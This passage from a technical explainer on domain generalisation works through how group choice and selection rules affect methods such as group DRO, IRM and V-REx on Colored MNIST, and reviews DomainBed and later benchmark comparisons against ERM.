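In this example, the choice of groups matters more than the choice between ERM and group DRO. Replacing ERM with group DRO made no difference when the groups were the environments, but grouping by label and colour changed the selected feature from colour to shape. To choose those groups, the developer had to know in advance that colour was the unreliable feature. If they had grouped by label and shape instead, the worst-group errors would be 15% for colour and 100% for shape, and group DRO would select colour. It would also select colour if they grouped by colour alone, because the error in both groups would be 15% for colour and 25% for shape.

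A bad division can also destroy useful information. If the developer shuffles the two environments together and splits the images at random, colour agrees with about 85% of the labels in each half. The variance and the difference within classes are then close to zero for colour as well, so there is little to penalise. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that something similar happened to the original MNIST digits, which came from different writers under different conditions. The dataset's creators shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers.

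A developer who hasn't recorded the colours may be able to infer the groups from an ERM model's mistakes, as JTT does. Here the mistakes are exactly the images with a misleading colour, so splitting each label's images by whether the model got them wrong recovers the four groups. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) reports that group DRO improves on standard training when it uses inferred environments in place of group labels.

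This approach works only if the feature that ERM prefers is the unreliable one. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) constructs four versions of the coloured digits, including some where colour is the stable feature, and notes that a developer can't tell from the training data alone which version they have. *ZIN* (2022) likewise argues that inputs and labels alone are not enough to separate spurious features from invariant ones. In the pooled data, colour agrees with 85% of the labels and shape with 75%, but we can't tell from these numbers which feature's agreement will change. The environment labels provide some evidence, because colour's agreement varies between environments and shape's does not.

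Even with the right groups, the 25% worst-group error holds only if the images within each group stay the same. If the new environment had messier handwriting and shape agreed with only 60% of the labels, "follow shape" would be wrong on 40% of images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that groups drawn too coarsely can hide failures inside them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also allows for shifts within each group. Such shifts substantially reduced the worst-group accuracy of DFR on coloured digits.

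### When colour is the better rule

Shape is the better choice only because the relationship between colour and label reverses in the new environment. If the new environment were a mixture of the training ones, the colour rule would misclassify 10% to 20% of images and the shape rule 25%, so using IRM or a strong variance penalty would reduce accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points. The two rules are equally accurate when colour agrees with 75% of the labels.

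*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) tests methods on both sides of that point, in environments where colour relates to the label as it did in training, is uninformative, or is reversed. When colour is uninformative, it agrees with the label half the time, so "follow shape" is 25 points more accurate than following colour. The paper compares each method with the best possible accuracy in each test environment. By that measure, "follow shape" isn't ideal in the reversed environment here either, because predicting the opposite of colour would be right 90% of the time.

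Suppose the new environment has reversed colour with probability $p$ and otherwise resembles the pooled training data. The expected error of "follow colour" is then $0.15 + 0.75p$, which exceeds the 25% error of using shape when $p$ is above about 13%. A fairly small chance of reversal is therefore enough to justify using shape, because the loss from a reversal is much larger than the gain when colour stays reliable.

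*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) argues that ERM is essentially the best option for someone who cares about average error, knows nothing else about the data, and can assume that training and test environments come from the same population. Rosenfeld and colleagues reach a related conclusion for a repeated version of the problem, in which the developer sees each new environment after predicting and can then retrain. They prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee lower regret (total loss beyond that of the best single predictor in hindsight) than ERM or a noisy variant of it. In the digit example, ERM would misclassify 90% of images in the first reversed environment. After retraining on all three environments, it would predict from shape instead of colour, because colour's average error would be 40%.

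Colored MNIST is an unusual dataset for testing these methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the other six datasets they compare, the environment changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to the labels.

### What two rules and 0–1 loss leave out

A real model doesn't have to follow a single rule. Suppose it follows colour on a random share $t$ of images and shape on the rest. Its V-REx objective is

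$$0.25 - 0.1\,t + 0.0025\,\lambda\,t^2,$$

which is lowest at $t = 20/\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is above 20. At $\lambda = 40$, the best model therefore still follows colour half of the time and errs on 57.5% of images in the new environment. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, it errs on 26.3%. Reliance on colour fades gradually as $\lambda$ grows, instead of stopping at 40.

Experiments with neural networks have used far larger penalty weights. *Fishr* (2021) lists the settings that a random search found for IRM on this dataset, including a penalty weight of about 91,257 after 190 warm-up steps. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reused IRM's settings for REx and changed only the penalty.

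The 0–1 loss counts only whether a prediction is right, so it ignores confidence. "Follow colour" is the most accurate rule based on colour in both training environments, so IRM's constraint would allow it under this loss. The constraint excludes colour only when the loss depends on how confident the predictions should be.

Kamath and colleagues work out the exact solutions for half the squared error, with labels of $-1$ and $+1$. When shape and colour disagree, ERM's output is 0.31 in the direction of colour, while IRM's is always 0.5 in the direction of shape. In the new environment, the loss is 0.985 for ERM and 0.375 for IRM, compared with 0.5 for always predicting zero. Under this loss, group DRO with the environments as groups gives the same predictor as training on the second environment alone. This predictor is less confident than ERM, with an output of only 0.14 in the direction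 of colour when the two features disagree. Its loss in the new environment is 0.83, and it still misclassifies 90% of the images there.

The calculations also use exact percentages, while training estimates them from mini-batches. With $n$ images per environment, sampling noise adds about $0.094/n$ to the expected variance for shape and $0.063/n$ for colour. With 32 images, this raises the $\lambda$ above which V-REx selects shape from 40 to about 66. With 12 or fewer, shape's expected variance is higher than colour's, so V-REx selects colour at any $\lambda$. *Fishr* lists settings that avoid this problem by using batches of 25,000 images, half of the dataset.

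The colour rule is easier to learn than the shape rule. A network can read the colour directly from the pixels, but it has to learn to recognise ten digits before it can follow shape. Even with an objective that favours shape, a model may follow colour if training stops too early.

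## How the methods compare in controlled tests

With the coloured digits, we know which of the two relevant features will fail. We don't know which features matter or which will fail in photographs or medical slides, so the only way to find out whether an objective helps is to train models with it and test them in environments held out from training. The best-known comparison of this kind uses DomainBed, software that trains every method on the same data, with the same network and the same amount of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released it in 2020 with nine methods. Their 2021 conference paper compares fourteen, which required training 58,000 models.

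### The design of DomainBed

| Dataset | Environments | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 levels of agreement between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles of rotation | 70,000 | 10 |
| VLCS | 4 collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | 4 styles | 9,991 | 7 |
| OfficeHome | 4 styles | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | 4 wildlife camera locations | 24,788 | 10 |
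| DomainNet | 6 styles | 586,575 | 345 |

For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hold out each environment in turn and train on the others. A dataset's score is the average accuracy over the held-out environments. They use a small convolutional network for the two digit datasets and, for the rest, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method on each held-out environment. They ran the whole study three times, drawing new settings, starting weights and data splits each time, and reported the mean. Their standard errors therefore include variation from the random choice of settings, which many papers leave out.

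The tests used several rules for choosing among the 20 trained models. One rule uses held-out images from the training environments, which any developer can do. Another uses labelled images from the test environment, which a developer wouldn't have, so its results show only what a method might achieve with much better tuning. The table gives average accuracy in per cent under these two rules, for ERM and the methods described in earlier sections. The columns without DomainNet are recalculated from the scores on the other six datasets.

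| Method | Training validation, all seven | Without DomainNet | Test validation, all seven | Without DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 70.9 | 68.7 | 73.2 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 70.1 | 67.9 | 73.7 |
| MLDG | 66.7 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 73.2 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 71.8 | 69.2 | 73.8 |
| MMD | 63.3 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 74.1 |
| DANN | 66.1 | 70.7 | 67.7 | 72.6 |
| CDANN | 65.6 | 70.2 | 68.2 | 73.2 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 70.6 | 66.9 | 73.4 |
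| V-REx | 65.6 | 71.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |

### How close the methods are to ERM

With training validation, CORAL scores 0.9 points above ERM, MLDG scores 0.1 points above ERM, and every other method in the table scores below ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point and that none of the improvements is statistically significant. They advise developers to use ERM or CORAL.

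Their own figures include an exception to the one-point claim. Under a third selection rule, which holds out each training environment in turn, CORAL averages 65.0% and ERM 63.2%, a difference of 1.8 points. Much of that gap comes from Terra Incognita and Colored MNIST, where results vary a lot between repetitions.

CORAL's most consistent gain is on OfficeHome, where it beats ERM by 2.0 to 2.8 points under all three rules, with standard errors of 0.8 or less. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 had a larger effect, raising ERM's average by 3.7 points.

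DomainBed suggests that many of the larger gains reported in earlier papers came from weak baselines. RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most, had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS but reached 85.2% in DomainBed, slightly below ERM's 85.5%. MetaReg's published 83.6% with a ResNet-50 is also below ERM's DomainBed result, although MetaReg beat the baseline in its own paper.

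The scores are so close partly because many of the methods can reduce to ERM. If the penalty weight in CORAL, IRM or V-REx is near zero, the objective is almost the ordinary average loss. A random search that includes small weights can therefore select a model that is practically the same as one trained with ERM, so a score close to ERM's doesn't show that the method's assumption was harmless.

The methods can differ more in a single environment than they do on average. On PACS, CORAL scored 88.3% on art paintings, compared with 84.7% for ERM, but it was 0.8 points behind ERM on cartoons. DANN scored 1.7 points higher than ERM on art paintings and 5.8 points lower on sketches. A developer working with one new environment could therefore see a gain or loss several times the average difference.

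### What DomainNet does to the averages

Under training validation, all nine methods score almost the same on two of the seven datasets: between 97.7% and 98.0% on Rotated MNIST, and between 51.5% and 52.1% on Colored MNIST. The differences in the overall average come from the other five datasets.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 |
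| Group DRO | 76.7 | 84.4 | 66.0 | 43.2 | 33.3 |
| MLDG | 77.2 | 84.9 | 66.8 | 47.7 | 41.2 |
| CORAL | 78.8 | 86.2 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 |
| MMD | 77.5 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 42.2 | 23.4 |
| DANN | 78.6 | 83.6 | 65.9 | 46.7 | 38.3 |
| CDANN | 77.5 | 82.6 | 65.8 | 45.8 | 38.3 |
| IRM | 78.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 |
| V-REx | 78.3 | 84.9 | 66.4 | 46.4 | 33.6 |

DomainNet accounts for about three-fifths of group DRO's deficit relative to ERM, three-quarters of MMD's and four-fifths of IRM's. Without DomainNet, V-REx matches ERM, and group DRO and MMD trail ERM by less than one point. The overall ranking therefore largely reflects results on DomainNet, which has 345 classes.

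MMD's low score there looks like a training failure rather than a steady weakness. Its standard error over three repetitions is 9.5 points, so the best and worst repetitions were at least 28 points apart. A developer watching the training curves would probably have discarded the bad runs.

Group DRO's result varies less (standard error 0.2), so it needs a different explanation. When the held-out style was infographics, group DRO scored 17.5% and ERM 18.8%, a relative drop of 7%. When infographics were among the training styles, the relative drop was between 13% and 28%. Infographics are cluttered and hard to classify, so their training loss may have stayed high whatever the model learned. Group DRO would then have given them most of the weight and too little to the other styles, as with the blurred slides in the earlier example. This is a guess, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't report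 the group weights, but anyone running the method can check it by plotting them.

### Colored MNIST under two selection rules

DomainBed uses the same three Colored MNIST environments as the worked example, but holds out each in turn for testing. When either of the two ordinary environments is held out, the training data include the reversed one. Colour then agrees with the label for about half of the pooled images, so even ERM learns to use shape. It scores 71.7% and 72.9% in these cases, close to the 75% achievable from shape alone.

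The methods differ only when the reversed environment is held out. The table gives accuracy there, and the average over all three environments.

| Method | Training validation, reversed | Training validation, average | Test validation, reversed | Test validation, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 51.5 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
| Group DRO | 10.0 | 52.1 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| MLDG | 9.8 | 51.5 | 29.1 | 58.2 |
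| CORAL | 9.9 | 51.5 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
| MMD | 9.9 | 51.5 | 50.6 | 63.3 |
| DANN | 10.0 | 51.5 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| CDANN | 10.2 | 51.7 | 33.8 | 59.5 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 52.0 | 58.5 | 67.7 |
| V-REx | 10.2 | 51.8 | 55.2 | 67.0 |

With training validation, every method scores about 10%, which is what a model gets by following colour. This includes IRM and V-REx, whose objectives favour shape. Of the 20 models in the search, the one that uses colour most has the highest accuracy on images from the training environments, so training validation picks it even if another model uses shape.

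With test validation, IRM and V-REx do much better than ERM, as the theory predicts, but they are still well short of 75%, and part of the improvement may not come from using shape. A model that ignores the image gets about 50% here, much more than one that follows colour, so selecting models by test accuracy will favour it. MMD's 50.6%, with a standard error of only 0.2, is what we would expect from guessing.

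The gains on Colored MNIST also distort the average. Under test validation and without DomainNet, V-REx has the highest average score in the first table, 1.3 points above ERM. Without Colored MNIST as well, V-REx is 0.2 points below ERM and IRM is 1.8 points below. Both methods help when the relationship between a feature and the label reverses, but on average they don't help when the main change is in how the images look.

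### Why group DRO's gains on Waterbirds are missing

Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO to raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 91.4%. In DomainBed, the same algorithm scored below ERM on all five photographic and artistic datasets. The results differ mainly because the two studies define groups differently.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give group DRO one group per training environment. When sketches are held out of PACS, the groups are photographs, art paintings and cartoons. The method can then move weight from photographs to cartoons, but it can't give more weight to photographs of dogs on unusual backgrounds, for example, because they are in the same group as many more ordinary photographs. On Waterbirds, by contrast, the groups separate out exactly the images on which the background misleads the model.

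Defining groups by both class and environment wouldn't solve this. OfficeHome would have 65 classes in each of three training styles, or 195 groups, with about 60 images in each before setting any aside for validation. These groups would correct for rare classes, but they would still contain both images where a spurious feature helps and images where it misleads. Groups like those in Waterbirds require a label for the spurious feature, which these datasets don't have.

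DomainBed reports average accuracy in an environment not seen in training, while Waterbirds results give accuracy on the worst of four groups, all of which were present in training. Group DRO isn't designed to improve average accuracy, and it slightly lowered it in Sagawa and colleagues' early-stopping experiments.

DomainBed's random search also used weaker regularisation than Sagawa and colleagues did. It draws the penalty on large parameters from between 0.000001 and 0.01, compared with their 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The comparison is rough because a penalty's effect also depends on the optimiser. But if the networks fitted nearly every training example, the group weights would have had little effect.

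DomainBed's result is therefore good evidence against expecting group DRO to raise average accuracy at a new site when the groups are whole environments. It provides little evidence about how group DRO performs when the developer knows the spurious feature and has labels for it.

### Tests on other kinds of shift

Three of DomainBed's seven datasets test whether a model can handle pictures in an unfamiliar style, an ability few developers need. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would label some cartoons, and they suggest hospitals and cities as more realistic environments.

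WILDS, which includes data from hospitals and wildlife cameras, comes closer to that. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that ERM was also hard to beat there and in tests of federated learning, where the data stay at the sites that collected them. It also cites an evaluation on ten datasets in which methods that used unlabelled data often failed to improve on strong ERM baselines.

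In the wildlife experiment by Eastwood and colleagues, CORAL, ERM, IRM and group DRO rank in the same order by average loss as they do in DomainBed. Their method, EQRM, did better than all four, so it was possible to improve on ERM with this data.

Yeom and colleagues compare methods on versions of five DomainBed datasets in which each environment has its own mix of common and rare classes. They took the figures for existing methods from Yang and colleagues (2022). They say they held out one environment at a time, but ERM's accuracy on PACS is 97.1% in their tests, compared with 85.5% in DomainBed, which suggests that the models had seen every style in training. If so, the tests measure how well methods handle changing class proportions rather than new environments. The table averages the results over the five datasets.

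| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.6 | 63.5 |
| Group DRO | 75.9 | 62.1 |
| MLDG | 77.8 | 62.7 |
| CORAL | 78.0 | 63.3 |
| MMD | 76.3 | 62.2 |
| DANN | 75.5 | 60.8 |
| IRM | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Fish | 78.1 | 63.2 |

None of these methods improves on ERM by more than half a point on average, and none improves performance in the worst environment. Group DRO's 62.1% is surprising because, when the groups are environments, the method is designed to improve performance in the worst one. The environment with the highest training loss may not be the one where the model performs worst in testing, especially if class proportions change between training and testing.

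Methods designed for imbalanced classes did better. Retraining only the classifier, the same idea as DFR, averaged 79.2%. Yeom and colleagues' own method, RC-ALIGN, which combines class-conditional alignment with simulated shifts, averaged 81.7%. When the problem is rare classes, addressing them directly seems to help more than treating each environment as a unit.

Yang and colleagues' comparison is still the broadest for changes in the mix of known groups. They found that how much a method helped depended on the type of shift. Chen and colleagues ran a small test of methods that match features or gradients, training linear classifiers on fixed features and measuring accuracy in the worst group.

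| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.6 | 72.2 | 68.8 |
| CORAL | 84.9 | 73.0 | 68.7 |
| Fishr | 86.1 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| CMA | 86.2 | 74.2 | 69.7 |

The largest gain over ERM is 2.7 points, for Fishr on MultiNLI, whereas group DRO gained 11 points on the same dataset in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the matching methods, because Chen and colleagues had already processed the features so that a single classifier would be optimal in every environment, which left little for a penalty to correct.

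### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Many recent papers still rely on DomainBed's scores from 2021. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), which tests its own optimiser, lists them as the baselines on PACS. The ERM and CORAL rows in Yeom and colleagues' main comparison also match DomainBed's figures exactly. Copying scores saves a lot of computing, but the new method is then run on different software and hardware, often with settings its developers know well, and compared with results from five years earlier.

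The old results can't be repeated exactly, even with the original code. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) found that the published random seeds produce different hyperparameters from those used for the published scores. The scores may still be correct, but a new run will sample different hyperparameters from the search.

*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) indicates roughly how much such a draw can matter. It proposes a new method and reruns some older ones for comparison. The table compares its results with those from DomainBed.

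| Method | PACS, DomainBed | PACS, rerun | VLCS, DomainBed | VLCS, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 84.1 | 77.5 | 74.5 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 82.9 | 78.8 | 75.6 |
| CDANN | 82.6 | 83.6 | 77.5 | 76.2 |

In the rerun, CORAL drops from first to last of the three methods on PACS, but its new score has a standard error of 1.1 points, so this order is uncertain. On VLCS, CDANN was level with ERM and is now 1.7 points above it. ERM and CORAL may both have done worse than before because researchers testing their own method have little reason to spend weeks tuning the alternatives.

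Baseline scores can also improve from one paper to the next. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists ERM at 44.0% on DomainNet, 3.1 points above DomainBed's figure. Its figures for CORAL (41.5%), MLDG (41.2%) and group DRO (33.3%) are the same as DomainBed's. ERM's 2.5-point lead over CORAL is therefore more likely to come from a better training setup, which CORAL did not get, than from ERM being the better method.

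Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by running all four of their methods themselves on five DomainBed datasets. They replaced the ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer, a newer type of network, and selected models by their performance on the test environment. ERM averaged 69.2%, CORAL 68.7%, Fishr 71.2% and their own CMA 71.5%. Two-thirds of CMA's lead over ERM comes from Colored MNIST, where CMA scored 62.5% and ERM 54.5%. On the other four datasets, CMA is one point ahead of ERM and CORAL is about one point behind it. CMA, too, seems to help mainly when a correlation reverses.

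On PACS, one training step took 0.36 seconds with ERM, 0.52 with CORAL, 0.68 with Fishr and 0.73 with CMA. A developer could therefore try about two settings of ERM in the time needed to try one setting of CMA.

Yeom and colleagues report a larger improvement. RC-ALIGN averages 73.0% across PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, compared with 68.9% for ERM, 69.2% for MLDG and 70.3% for CORAL. The gap to ERM is bigger than the differences between reruns described above, so it probably isn't all due to a weak baseline. But some of RC-ALIGN's gain comes from mixing pairs of training examples, and methods based on quite different ideas come close to it. For example, SWAD looks for parameters around which the loss changes little, without comparing environments, and averages 72.0% in the same comparison.

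*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports the most new runs of these recent papers, with 540 in total across ERM, CORAL, group DRO, IRM and V-REx on PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita. It aims to compare ways of choosing a checkpoint within each run rather than to rank the five methods, and its hyperparameter search, with three draws per method, is much narrower than DomainBed's.

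DomainBed's main finding is still the usual starting point. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites it as the reason for asking the same question about models that combine several types of input. The newer results give some reason to think that particular methods can beat ERM by a few points. They don't yet replace DomainBed, because most come from the developers of the winning method and none retunes all the main alternatives on the same scale.

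### How far a negative result reaches

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn against overgeneralising their conclusion. They argue that a claim that a method doesn't outperform ERM can only be tested in a specific setting, and that readers have to judge whether that setting is relevant to them. They also allow that better implementations of some methods might beat ERM.

The number of tuning trials could also affect the comparison. With a ResNet-50, ERM has four settings to tune (the learning rate, batch size, dropout and the penalty on large parameters). DANN has more than ten, including the size and depth of its environment classifier and how often to update it. Twenty random trials cover four settings far better than they cover ten, so giving every method the same budget favours the simplest one. On PACS, ERM scored 85.2% after 100 trials, no better than after 20, but DANN might still gain from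 a longer search. Developers also have limited budgets, though, so a method that needs hundreds of runs to match ERM isn't attractive.

It is also unclear how much improvement was possible. If no feature that a ResNet-50 can learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons works well on sketches, every method will do about equally badly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raise this possibility but have no upper limit on accuracy to compare with. A developer who has labelled examples from the held-out environment could estimate one by training a model on those too. If that model is barely better than ERM, the dataset can't show whether another method would help.

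Positive results also depend on the test setup. Group DRO's success on Waterbirds depends on having labels for the background, and IRM's success on Colored MNIST depends on a correlation between colour and label that reverses at test time and on access to the test environment for tuning. Developers should give most weight to comparisons that resemble their own problem in what changes between environments, what the group labels record and which data are available for tuning. If no such comparison exists, another method is worth using only if it beats a well-tuned ERM model on the developer's own held-out environments.

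## Choosing settings and testing the result without data from the new environment

To tune a model, a developer trains it with several settings and keeps the version that scores best on data held out from training. Normally those data come from the same source as the test data. In domain generalisation the developer has no data from the new environment, so they must score the models on other data and assume the ranking will hold there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that a method without a rule for choosing them is incomplete.

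### Four rules and what they assume

Pooled validation is the rule that requires the least computation. The developer sets aside part of each training environment (20% in DomainBed), pools these parts, and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes the new environment is similar to the training environments.

A second rule leaves out one training environment at a time. For each setting, the developer trains without hospital 1 and tests on it, does the same for every other hospital, and averages the results. The developer then retrains on all the hospitals with the best setting. This assumes that the training environments and the new one are drawn from the same population, as in quantile risk minimisation. A simpler version, which WILDS uses, reserves one environment for validation throughout.

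Accuracy in a single validation environment can be a poor guide to accuracy in a new one. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) measured accuracy in a validation environment and a test environment after every pass over the data. On digits with a different set of colours in each environment, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.98 for one method but 0.31 for DANN. On the tumour slides there was practically no correlation, so the checkpoint that did best at the validation hospital was no more likely than others to do well at the test hospital.

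The third rule picks the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. It assumes the new environment is a mixture of the known groups and needs group labels for the validation data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argue that selecting models this way amounts to using test information, at least for methods said not to need group labels.

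Small groups also make the chosen model's validation score too high. Suppose 20 models are each right on 80% of a group, and the validation set has 20 examples from it. If the models' errors are independent, the best score will be about 95% on average. Models tend to fail on the same examples, so the actual overestimate is smaller, but the developer still needs fresh data to estimate the chosen model's accuracy.

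The last rule uses labelled data from the test environment. It gives only a rough ceiling on performance, because a developer with such data could train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit each method to 20 evaluations on the test environment, one per setting, and score only the final checkpoint. They note that this ceiling can still be too low, because the 20 settings may not include a good one.

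### How a rule can undo a method

V-REx on the coloured digits illustrates how much the rule matters. In the earlier calculation, a model trained with penalty weight $\lambda$ follows colour on a fraction $20/\lambda$ of the images, or on all of them if $\lambda$ is below 20. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent under each rule. Each group is a combination of label and colour.

| $\lambda$ | Pooled validation | Leaving one environment out | Worst group | New environment |
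|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 40 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| 100 | 77.0 | 85.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| 1,000 | 75.2 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 73.7 |

Pooled validation ranks the models in exactly the wrong order, because colour predicts the label in the training environments. The developer would choose $\lambda = 0$, which is ERM, and might conclude that V-REx doesn't help.

Leaving one environment out can't help choose $\lambda$ when there are only two training environments. Each run then trains on a single environment, so there is no variance between losses to penalise and every value of $\lambda$ gives the same model. With more environments the penalty has an effect, but the developer is still tuning it on one environment fewer than the final model will use.

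This rule can favour models that learn nothing. Suppose the reversed environment is one of the two used for training. A model trained on either one predicts from colour and is right on only 10% to 20% of images in the other, while a model that ignores the image is right on half. This may explain why ERM averaged 34.2% accuracy on Colored MNIST with this rule and 52.0% with pooled validation in the first release of DomainBed's results.

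Choosing $\lambda$ by the method's own objective, including the penalty, doesn't work either. The V-REx objective is 0.15 at $\lambda = 0$ and about 0.249 at $\lambda = 1{,}000$, so ERM again has the lowest value. The objective is more useful for choosing a learning rate or a stopping point once $\lambda$ is fixed.

A developer can instead decide in advance how much pooled accuracy to give up, and then use the strongest penalty within that limit. Here, a limit of ten points leads to $\lambda = 1{,}000$, and a limit of two points leads to ERM. The developer still has to judge how likely a reversal is, but does so before seeing the results. Another option, suggested in the paper that introduced REx, is to choose settings that do well across all the environments of a separate dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that this works only if the two datasets are sufficiently related.

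Researchers are also looking for scores that don't rely on validation accuracy. *TopoGeoScore* (Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen, 2026) ranks checkpoints by the geometry of their features on the training environments alone. If unlabelled data from the new environment arrive later, a developer can use them to predict each model's accuracy there and choose between models. *ODP Bench* (2025) covers this task.

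### The cost of leaving environments out

With four training environments and 20 settings, pooled validation needs 20 runs, while leaving out one environment at a time needs $4 \times 20 = 80$, plus a final run on all four.

That gives the developer a model but no estimate of how well it will perform in a new environment, because its settings were chosen for scoring best on the same four environments. A fair estimate requires testing on a fifth environment that plays no part in the choice. Testing on each of the five in turn takes $5 \times 81 = 405$ runs, and repeating everything three times to measure the variation brings the total to 1,215, compared with 300 for pooled validation.

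The developer can avoid about half of this work. When hospital 1 is the test hospital and hospital 2 is left out for validation, the model trains on hospitals 3, 4 and 5. It trains on the same three when the roles are swapped. Five hospitals form ten pairs, so if every search uses the same 20 settings, 200 tuning runs are enough instead of 400. If that is still too many, the developer could search fewer settings, but should make the same cut for ERM.

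The extra computation needed to leave one environment out doesn't guarantee a better choice of settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that, for several datasets and methods, pooled validation did better. No method clearly beat ERM with pooled validation either, so they don't conclude that it is the right rule.

### Finding the cause of a failure

A low score in a held-out environment doesn't show what went wrong. Galstyan and colleagues divide the error into four parts by freezing the model's features and fitting new classifiers to them. Suppose a model misclassifies 3% of patches from its training hospitals and 30% from a new one. The developer makes two more measurements, shown in the middle rows of the table.

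| Measurement | Error | Increase | What a large increase indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model at the training hospitals | 3% | 3 | Underfitting |
| Best new classifier for the new hospital, tested there | 5% | 2 | The features don't separate the classes at the new hospital |
| Best single classifier for all hospitals, tested at the new one | 8% | 3 | The features separate the classes, but differently from the training hospitals |
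| Trained model at the new hospital | 30% | 22 | A good shared classifier exists, but training didn't find it |

In this example the features are nearly good enough, and the classifier accounts for 22 of the 30 points. Retraining the last layer on more balanced data, as DFR does, would be a sensible next step. If the second row had been 25%, no new last layer of the same kind could have brought the error at that hospital much below 25%, and the developer would need better features. A large error in the first row often means a penalty is too strong.

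The measurements need labels from an environment that the model hasn't trained on. The developer can leave one of the hospitals out of training, fit the new classifiers on half of its patients, and test them on the other half. Galstyan and colleagues assume that each class is equally common in every environment, so the results would be harder to interpret if class frequencies differed between hospitals.

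They found different causes in their two datasets. On the coloured digits, most methods produced features that were indistinguishable across the training environments but still distinguishable in the new one. The features separated the digits in the new environment, yet the trained classifiers usually misclassified more than 80% of the images. The exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between the features and the environment. With a well-chosen penalty weight, its error in the new environment was 9%, the same as in training.

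On the tumour slides, the largest part of the better models' error came from features that didn't separate tumour from healthy tissue at the new hospital. Models whose features were more alike across hospitals didn't have lower error, and making the features more alike sometimes coincided with worse separation. This is evidence against choosing the alignment model with the lowest discrepancy.

Galstyan and colleagues then froze the features of a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained only the classifier. The error at the test hospital was 7.7% with ERM, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. Group DRO and IRM did no better than ERM on the frozen features, with errors of 7.8% and 8.1%. The comparison with training from scratch doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the frozen network also had a different design and had seen many more images. The estimates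 are also approximate, since one model reached an error of 9.7% at the validation hospital, where the supposed lower limit was 12.3%.

Accuracy can drop sharply even when the model hasn't learned a spurious correlation. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes a network trained on cat and dog pictures whose colour was uncorrelated with the label. Tinting every test picture green still lowered its accuracy by at least 20%. Here, environment penalties may have little to correct, and training on pictures with more varied colours is a more direct remedy.

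### Testing one model in several environments

Yu and colleagues object that DomainBed searches for settings separately for each held-out environment, whereas a deployed model has to work in many new environments with the same settings. They also point out that researchers can use what they know about the test environment to narrow the range of settings, even if they then follow the official rule.

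They measured how much such knowledge could help on NICO++, a set of photographs taken in conditions such as grass, water and dim light. They trained on three conditions, tested on the other three, and compared choosing settings by pooled validation with choosing them by test accuracy. Using test accuracy added 1.26 points on average when each test condition could have its own settings, and 0.72 when the same settings had to be used for all three. When the training and test conditions were swapped, the gains were 0.49 and 0.10 points respectively. CORAL's average lead over ERM in DomainBed is about one point, so undisclosed tuning on the test environment could produce a lead of that size.

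Yu and colleagues recommend testing each model in several environments and pretraining without labels, because labelled pretraining images may resemble the test images. Under their full protocol, CORAL led ERM by 2.1 points with a ResNet-50 but by only 0.1 with a vision transformer. Fishr fell from third to eighth of ten methods with the ResNet-50, but only half a point separated fifth place from eighth, so the change in rank means little. MMD rose from last to fifth, perhaps partly because Yu and colleagues had changed the range of its penalty weight after finding that MMD wouldn't train. Their search uses 12 models where DomainBed uses 60, so it needs less compute but its results depend more on chance.

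### Do the benchmarks test for spurious features?

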